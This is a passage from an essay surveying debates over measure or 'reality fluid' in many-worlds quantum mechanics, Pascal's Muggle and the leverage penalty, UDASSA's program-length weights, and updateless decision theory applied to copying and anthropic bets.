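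But counting branches before the split would have given even odds, so the argument needs a premise that events in the surroundings leave the odds unchanged. Sebens and Carroll defend a principle of this kind. It is plausible in everyday life, where a distant speck of dust doesn't affect anyone's chances. But anyone who thinks that the number of branches matters will reject it, and it comes close to assuming that splitting conserves weight. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, also objected to the starting point, doubting that the theory gives experimenters this kind of uncertainty.

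Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, generalize the charge of circularity, arguing that no argument can reach a conclusion about probability unless its premises already contain some notion of probability. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, the fraction of red marbles is 43%, but this is not the probability of anything until someone draws a marble. In the many-worlds interpretation, nothing corresponds to the draw, because every branch occurs. They also argue that experimenters cannot simply infer the Born rule from past results. Almost any pattern of results occurs in some branch, so experimenters would first have to assume that their branch's past is a good guide to its future.

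They also reject making the Born rule an axiom. Branches emerge from the behavior of the whole quantum state, much as tables emerge from chemistry, and are not basic objects of the theory. On their view, a physicist can no more add an axiom about the probabilities of branches than a chemist can add one that tables are yellow.

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, replies that the axiom is legitimate. He grants that the Born rule does not follow from the rest of the theory, but points out that collapse theories, in which only one outcome occurs, have to postulate it too. He says the probability concerns which record a future version of the experimenter will have, since every record is certain to exist. If a dealer shuffles four aces and deals one to each of four players, someone is sure to receive the ace of spades, but each player still has a one-in-four chance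 of it.

Baxter is right that many worlds should not have to derive what its rivals assume. His card analogy is less convincing. A shuffle selects who gets which ace, but nothing selects among the later experimenters. The players are also different people before the deal, whereas one experimenter becomes all of the later ones. Baxter acknowledges the second difference but denies that the odds in the card game depend on it. He challenges critics to explain why probability should require that only one outcome exists, when each later experimenter has only one record. Adlam and Barandes would presumably answer that probability requires a selection.

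Baxter's axiom is very close to the basic law that Yudkowsky did not want to accept. Baxter's comparison with collapse theories also shows that Yudkowsky's complaint applies beyond many worlds, because a single world with irreducible chances has a third ingredient too. But Baxter does not need to call the weights degrees of realness. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) likewise treats a branch containing life as fully actual even if its weight is tiny, while keeping the weight for prediction and for testing the theory. This avoids the strange idea that one experimenter is less real than another, but it doesn't explain why experimenters should expect to see results with more weight.

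### Sharing out a fixed total

The weights of quantum branches at least add up to 1. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky extends this feature to a whole multiverse to deal with a problem about very large numbers. A stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) using powers from outside our universe, which is supposedly a simulation.

If the stranger had promised only a googol of lives, the story's complexity could offset the promise, because a hypothesis that takes 332 bits to specify has a prior probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Offsetting a googolplex would take more than a googol bits, but a very short program can compute that number, so anyone who multiplies probabilities by lives should apparently pay the stranger. Still larger numbers also have short programs, so the sum of value over all hypotheses does not converge, and even ordinary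 actions have no definite expected value.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested what Yudkowsky calls a *leverage penalty*. If the fate of N people depends on one person, only about one in N can be that person, so your prior probability of being that person should be about 1/N. The expected number of lives at stake is then about one, whatever number the stranger names. Enough evidence can still convince you that you are important. Yudkowsky estimates a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ that we are among the hundred billion humans whose actions could affect 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes deliver around a million bits a second. But no human could take in enough evidence to overcome a penalty of one in a googolplex.

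The leverage penalty alone does not make the sums finite, because a promise to save N lives has an expected value of one life for every N. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with the usual complexity penalty. He then asked what reality would have to be like for the combined penalty to describe actual proportions and not just our uncertainty.

His answer was a multiverse that contains every mathematically possible universe, an idea of the physicist Max Tegmark. Each universe receives an amount of reality fluid equal to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. It divides this amount equally among its N causal nodes, the elements that act on one another within it. Each node therefore gets

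2⁻ᴷ / N

A universe with K = 20 and N = 1,000 receives 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, and each node gets about 10⁻⁹. A universe with a program one bit longer and 10¹⁰⁰ nodes receives half that total, and each node gets about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁷.

Suppose that nothing at a single node can be worth more than some amount *v*. The most that a whole universe can contribute to the sum is then

N × (2⁻ᴷ / N) × *v* = 2⁻ᴷ × *v*

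The number of nodes cancels out, because a stranger who names a bigger number is describing a universe whose inhabitants are each less real. Adding up all the universes gives *v* times the sum of the 2⁻ᴷ terms, and that sum is at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Some such condition is necessary because there are 2ᴷ strings of K bits. If every string were the shortest program for some universe, each length would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite.

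Yudkowsky pointed out that this works only if every universe has finitely many nodes, or if an infinite universe can somehow divide a finite amount among infinitely many. It can't divide the amount equally, because equal shares would add up to either infinity or zero. Shares of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on would add up to 1, but then something has to determine which node gets the half. He also allowed that perhaps only our beliefs, not reality, need a finite total. He first called the question of which prior to use "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open". He also worried that the proposal might have crazy consequences for anthropic problems.

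In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky kept measure so that lawful copies of a person could outweigh Boltzmann brains. The new model gives little weight to universes with long, complicated programs, but a universe with simple laws could still produce more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people. Equal shares would then favor the brains. UDASSA, a rival rule, instead weights each observer-moment according to program length. A fixed total also doesn't stop the lottery trick. Rocks have causal nodes too, so a winner who turned a mountain into processors and ran a trillion copies of themselves would take over the mountain's share of the fluid.

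### Disputes over the leverage penalty

Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" that adjusts probabilities to prevent bad decisions. He would refuse the stranger because people who pay in response to such claims attract more of them. He compares this to robbers, who carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and who would carry bananas if people paid when threatened with those. But he would pay once the stranger tears a hole in the sky, since nobody who can do that needs to lie for five dollars.

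A commenter replied that the harm from attracting liars falls in the ordinary world, so without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex of lives outweighs it. Mowshowitz answered that his choice is also correlated with the choices of similar people in the stranger's other simulations, so the benefits of refusing could be vast as well. If so, he would have to compare two unimaginably large quantities, and his rule about robbers gives no way to do that.

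Alex Mennen, in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, objects to the penalty itself. Suppose that value is proportional to the number of people, and that you are choosing a policy for all your copies. In one possible world, a being with real powers approaches one of your N copies and controls the fates of the rest, which favors paying. A defender of the penalty replies that a world with N copies and only ordinary liars is far more probable, which favors refusing. Mennen then considers a world with N² copies, N of whom each meet a being who controls N lives, and the defender answers with a world of N² copies and only liars. The verdict keeps alternating, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + .... According to Mennen, this happens because the argument for the penalty gives no reason to think that the expected number of people is finite.

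A finite total of reality fluid would remove this obstacle, as Mennen agrees. Each larger world could then contribute no more than its own share, however many people it held. The stranger's claim would also imply that you are far less real than you thought. Suppose you believe that your measure is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the stranger claims to control minds with a googolplex times as much. The total is only 1, so if the claim is true, your own measure must be less than one in a googolplex. You can refuse if you think the probability of your measure being that small is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

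Mennen doubts that we have strong reasons to believe in such a measure. The universe might be infinite and so uniform that no place in it is easier to pick out than any other. If the measure instead reflects only a person's preferences, Mennen sees no reason to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience elsewhere. A commenter replied that nobody can care equally about infinitely many places, so having any preferences at all seems to require some measure. On this view, a measure can be natural or unnatural, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is physically real.

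## Two attempts to do without the mystery: program length and updateless choice

In Yudkowsky's multiverse, an infinite universe cannot divide its reality fluid equally among its places, and nothing determines which places should get more. UDASSA settles this by giving more weight to places that take fewer bits to describe.

The rule is older than Yudkowsky's phrase. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Hal Finney (2005) summarized it for the same list in *UD + ASSA*, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in April 2011. By then Dai had abandoned it for updateless decision theory, or UDT.

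The name joins two ideas. To get the universal distribution, imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits. A particular program of L bits turns up with a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. The weight of an observer-moment *x* is the probability that the machine outputs a description of it:

m(*x*) = the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs that output *x*

Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you then treat your present experience as a random draw from all observer-moments, in proportion to these weights. Short programs dominate the sum because each extra bit halves a program's contribution.

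Finney suspected that most of our weight comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks an observer out of it. Writing out every detail of an experience would presumably take far more bits. Suppose a world takes 100 bits to describe and has 2⁴⁰ places in it, about a trillion. The address of a typical place takes 40 bits, so an observer-moment there weighs about 2⁻¹⁴⁰. If a landmark's address takes only 10 bits, an observer-moment beside it weighs about 2⁻¹¹⁰, roughly a billion times more.

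Yudkowsky's formula, 2⁻ᴷ/N, also gives the typical place a weight of 2⁻¹⁴⁰, but it gives the landmark the same weight. In an infinite world, the address of the *n*th place takes slightly more than log₂ *n* bits, so UDASSA's weights shrink fast enough to have a finite total. The two rules may also give different results for the stranger who promises to save a googolplex of lives. "The one person who controls everyone's fate" could be a short address however many people there are, in which case UDASSA would not impose the leverage penalty.

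Under UDASSA, Boltzmann brains should have little weight, because specifying when and where a particular one appears takes an enormous number of bits. In a 2026 discussion, a commenter proposed a shorter program that first describes an ordinary person and then searches the later chaos for the first identical brain. If the search instruction adds 20 bits, the brain has about a millionth of the person's weight, far more than UDASSA's supporters had assumed.

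### Copies and thick computers

Finney wrote that "copies count", even exact ones. Christiano agreed, arguing that two copies in different places have addresses of about equal length, so together they have twice the weight of one person. This would mean that the lottery trick works.

But an address could also describe the original winner and then specify which copy to select. With a trillion copies, that takes about 40 more bits for each one, which cancels the gain. A commenter made this objection to a smaller copying problem of Dai's. Whether the trick works under UDASSA therefore depends on whether the copies' own locations are as easy to describe as the original's.

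Christiano thought that UDASSA did settle the thick computer case. If a computer is two atoms thick, a program can find the person on it by pointing to either layer, so the person has twice the weight they would have on a computer one atom thick. Slicing the computer in half doesn't change the number of descriptions. Yudkowsky later came to suspect the same.

A commenter replied that an address might instead be an instruction to "follow this computer", whatever its thickness. Suppose the computer loses a layer if a coin lands heads. If addresses point to layers, the simulated person should expect tails with a probability of two thirds. If they follow the computer, the probability stays near a half. Dai raised a different doubt. If a computer twice as thick gives you twice the weight, moving to a thin one should be as bad for you as a coin flip that might end your simulation, but few people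 would be indifferent between the two.

Christiano also applied the rule to quantum branches. A program that outputs your experience has to include a method of selecting a branch. Selection by squared amplitudes fits what we observe, and it is simpler than selection by unsquared amplitudes because the total of the squares stays constant over time. Christiano counted the selection method as one of the laws of physics, supported by past observations like any other, and did not claim to have derived the Born rule. The selection method is still the third ingredient that Yudkowsky wanted to explain, although UDASSA at least provides a way to compare it with its rivals.

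### Objections to program length

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, pointed out that there are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and could not imagine what would justify choosing one of them. The usual answer, which Finney repeats in *Summary of UDASSA*, is that switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor, because any machine can run a program that simulates another. But if the simulation program takes 30 bits, that factor could cancel the landmark's billionfold advantage. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a machine whose programming language has Bigfoot built into it, so that "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a short program. Predictions based on different machines would converge given unlimited evidence, but a person about to open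 the door has only limited evidence.

Nobody can calculate the weights exactly either, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them. Finney thought approximations were good enough. Dai worried more about the assumption that everything real is computable, since computation is only a small part of mathematics. Matolcsi recalls an example of Dai's in which trustworthy aliens say they have a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computable universe contains such a device, so a believer in UDASSA would have to give the aliens' claim a probability of zero, whatever the aliens demonstrated.

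The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the most detailed criticism in 2021. He imagines a million identical people in numbered rooms, and supposes that the shortest way to pick one out is by room number. In his version of the machine, each extra symbol divides the weight by three. The number 10 takes three more binary digits than the number 1, so on this view you are 27 times more likely to be in room 1 than in room 10.

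Now suppose there are only rooms 1 and 2. You should be 75% confident of being in room 1, and should accept a bet that pays $30 if you are and costs $70 if you aren't, since 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5. But both people reason this way, so together they lose $40 every time. Carlsmith could not believe that the number on the door could so strongly affect who he was likely to be.

A defender can say that room numbers are only an illustration and that real addresses would treat people more evenly. Carlsmith replied that nobody knows what the shortest addresses are. A program that selects a random location gives different results from one that selects a random observer, and a writer who guesses between them can get whatever answer they wanted. This seems to me his more serious objection, because it also undermines the cases where UDASSA looks sensible, including the thick computer. He conceded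 that if there are infinitely many identical people, any theory with ordinary probabilities must favor some of them over others.

That advantage is why people still use the theory in infinite ethics, which tries to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. If infinitely many apple trees exist, planting another does not increase their number, but it does increase a total in which each tree has a finite weight. But people who are easy to find then matter more. In the 2026 discussion, Matolcsi noted that a civilization could increase its own importance by building the biggest obelisk, because a short program could then locate the civilization.

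Dai's remaining objection is that UDASSA gives a weight to each person's experience at each moment but does not connect the moments. For example, if someone copies you and later copies the copy, your chance of ending up as the original could be one half or one third, depending on whether copying divides a person's weight. Finney had acknowledged the same problem in 2005, when he asked whether you are first one observer-moment and then another.

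### Choosing a policy instead

Dai came to think that the weight of your own observer-moment was the wrong thing to ask about. He argues this in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* with a thought experiment in which a mad scientist has imprisoned you in a simulation and offers to support your family if you correctly guess whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. If copies count fully, 0 has a weight of 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 and the other results have a combined weight of 0.9, so you should be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. Yet if you guess "not 0", your family gets the money in nine cases out of ten.

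Dai concluded that you should consider the measure of the outcomes you care about and ignore your own measure. A commenter objected that the 91% figure might still be correct, because the scientist pays once per universe, not once per copy. The example shows that you can decide without using the 91%, but it does not refute that figure.

UDT turns this into a general method. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a later version:

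EU(f) = the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all E

Here f is a policy, a list of what to do in response to every possible input. E is a possible course of events, M(f, E) is the weight of those events if you adopt the policy, and U(E) is how good they are. You choose the policy with the highest total before considering any input, then do whatever it prescribes for the input you receive, without ever asking which of your copies you are.

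In the die game, "not 0" scores 0.9 and "0" scores 0.1. If the scientist instead gave a chocolate bar to every copy who guessed correctly, and you valued each bar equally, "0" would score 9.1 and "not 0" would score 0.9. The number of copies now affects the choice, but only because you care about what each one gets.

The formula still contains weights. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai 2009) considers four possible meanings for them. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which it is. Perhaps all possible worlds are real, and the weights express beliefs about which one you are in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, which Dai notes is also called the "reality fluid" view. Or perhaps all are real, and the weights express how much you care about each. Dai finds every option arbitrary but leans toward the last because people are allowed to have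 arbitrary values.

Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, describes two universes with measures of 0.9 and 0.1 that are identical until an experiment gives a different result in each. Someone offers you an even bet of $10 on the result in the first universe. The standard answer is to accept, since the expected gain is $8. But if the measures only express how much someone cares about each universe, a person who cares about both equally can refuse without making a mistake.

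A commenter asked why people should not then choose to care only about worlds where their wishes come true. Dai answered that people do not have such preferences, and would not spend all their money on lottery tickets if they learned that every world was real. That is probably true, but it does not explain why people who try wishful thinking find that it fails.

A measure of caring can also conflict with morality. Carlsmith pointed out that someone guided by program length might give the person in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the person in room 100, even though both people's suffering would be equally real. Dai's approach does not require this, because he thought a measure of caring could depend on more than program length. But if it can depend on anything, we can no longer use the measure to decide how to treat copies.

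### Bets on the lottery

*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, by Stuart Armstrong, replaces questions about what to expect with bets. The odds against winning a lottery are a million to one, and a win produces a trillion copies of you, who later merge. The bet is whether to give up a chocolate bar so that a future version of you could have two.

Before the draw, Armstrong cares about the average welfare of his future copies. Giving up a bar so that the merged winner can have two is worth −1 + 2/1,000,000, so he refuses. After the copying, but before anyone knows the result, each copy cares about itself. Armstrong also assumes that you are more likely to be in a world with more copies of you, which makes the odds 10¹² × 10⁻⁶, or a million to one in favor of having won. Each copy therefore expects to gain almost one bar by giving up one now for two if it has won. (Armstrong says nearly two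 bars, but he overlooks the bar that winners give up.) His earlier self would pay to prevent the copies from accepting, which makes the money pump possible.

With UDT, you make a single choice in advance. If you value the average across copies, accepting the later bet loses a bar in nearly every case and gains one in a millionth of cases, so you refuse. If you add up the bars instead, a trillion winners each gain one, and the policy's expected gain is nearly a million bars. Both answers are consistent, but you first have to decide whether a trillion people with chocolate are better than one. As Armstrong notes, crediting Dai, UDT moves the difficulty from probability to the utility function.

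In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong develops this approach and argues that a few principles can settle many such problems once the decision is fully specified. Sleeping Beauty is the standard example. Researchers put a woman to sleep and flip a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of each waking.

Matolcsi supposes that at every waking she can choose between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate with probability *p*. If two tastings count twice as much as one, she is indifferent when *p* is 1/3. If identical experiences count only once, she is indifferent when

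*p*/2 + (1 − (1 − *p*)²)/2 = 1/2

which makes *p* about 0.382. If these bets define her probability of heads, it depends on how she values repeated experiences.

Katja Grace, who has written on anthropic reasoning, tried to keep using probabilities. In her smaller lottery, the odds are even and a win leads to four copies of you. She argued that you can expect a 50% chance of winning before the draw, while anyone who wakes after the copying should be 80% confident that they won. If your future follows a single path, these answers do not conflict, because most of the later winners are not the ticket buyer's future self. This requires some fact about which winner you become. A commenter could not see what that fact would be, other than "a magical pixie dust trail" from one person to the other.

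Dai commented that anthropic reasoning cannot exist apart from a decision theory, because otherwise nothing constrains it. Grace replied that she had no reason to trust her intuitions about decisions more than her knowledge of probability, and that people are often motivated to justify the decisions they already favor. Armstrong's example of the chocolate bets gives her point some support, since it began with intuitions about what to choose and led to a money pump.

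### What will I see next?

Yudkowsky rejected UDT as an answer to his problem. In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he wrote that it "tells us what to do" but "not what to anticipate seeing happen next". He also complained that it would go on giving weight to 2 + 2 = 5, which he would never see. Dai replied that in his version you do learn from your own calculations, and ignore only outside input when choosing a policy. This did not answer the main complaint, which was about anticipation. When Dai asked why anticipation mattered if a machine could already work out what to do, Yudkowsky said that he cared about what he would see next.

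Dai had raised much the same difficulty himself. Human preferences are largely about expected experiences, and there is no obvious way to translate them into preferences about worlds. If someone is going to torture you in an hour, should you spend the time making copies of yourself who will escape, so that you have less reason to expect the torture? You can't choose a policy until you decide how much the copies matter to you, and most people would want to know what they will experience before they decide.

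Dai had been thinking about such cases since 1997, and early on he spent a lot of time trying to make probabilities of future experiences work. By the time of this discussion he had given up and concluded that these probabilities should play no role in a decision theory for people who can copy and merge themselves. He thought that someone else might find what he had missed. Twelve years after the essay, he told another reader who asked that he knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on the problem.

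### Where the measure goes

A commenter on Yudkowsky's leverage penalty separated two questions that people often confuse: how to reason when you might be any of several observers, and how the "magic reality-fluid" is distributed. The commenter thought UDT had greatly improved our understanding of the first. It helps less with the second because it works with any weights in M, so a believer in reality fluid can use it as easily as someone who thinks the weights are preferences. Only the caring interpretation gets rid of the fluid, but it leaves the observed frequencies of quantum results hard to explain.

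UDASSA, by contrast, keeps the fluid and gives a formula for it. It doesn't explain the choice of machine, or why the length of a program should affect what anyone experiences. In December 2022, *what does probability really mean* reported the impression that many people preferred a measure of caring to an objective reality fluid, but expressed reservations about that view.

*PSA*, a LessWrong post from 2026, looks for a way to avoid both. It suggests adding up every occurrence of each possible experience, using a number system in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently defended such numbers for comparing infinite quantities. The proposal does not yet solve the problem of Boltzmann brains, and the result of an infinite sum can depend on the order of its terms. The author thinks that a universal Turing machine might supply the order, which would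 probably bring back program length. A commenter objected that counting cannot give the right odds for a biased quantum coin, where the two results have unequal weights. The author replied that within a single universe integrals could replace the sums, and that for a quantum coin they would use the measure that quantum mechanics already provides.
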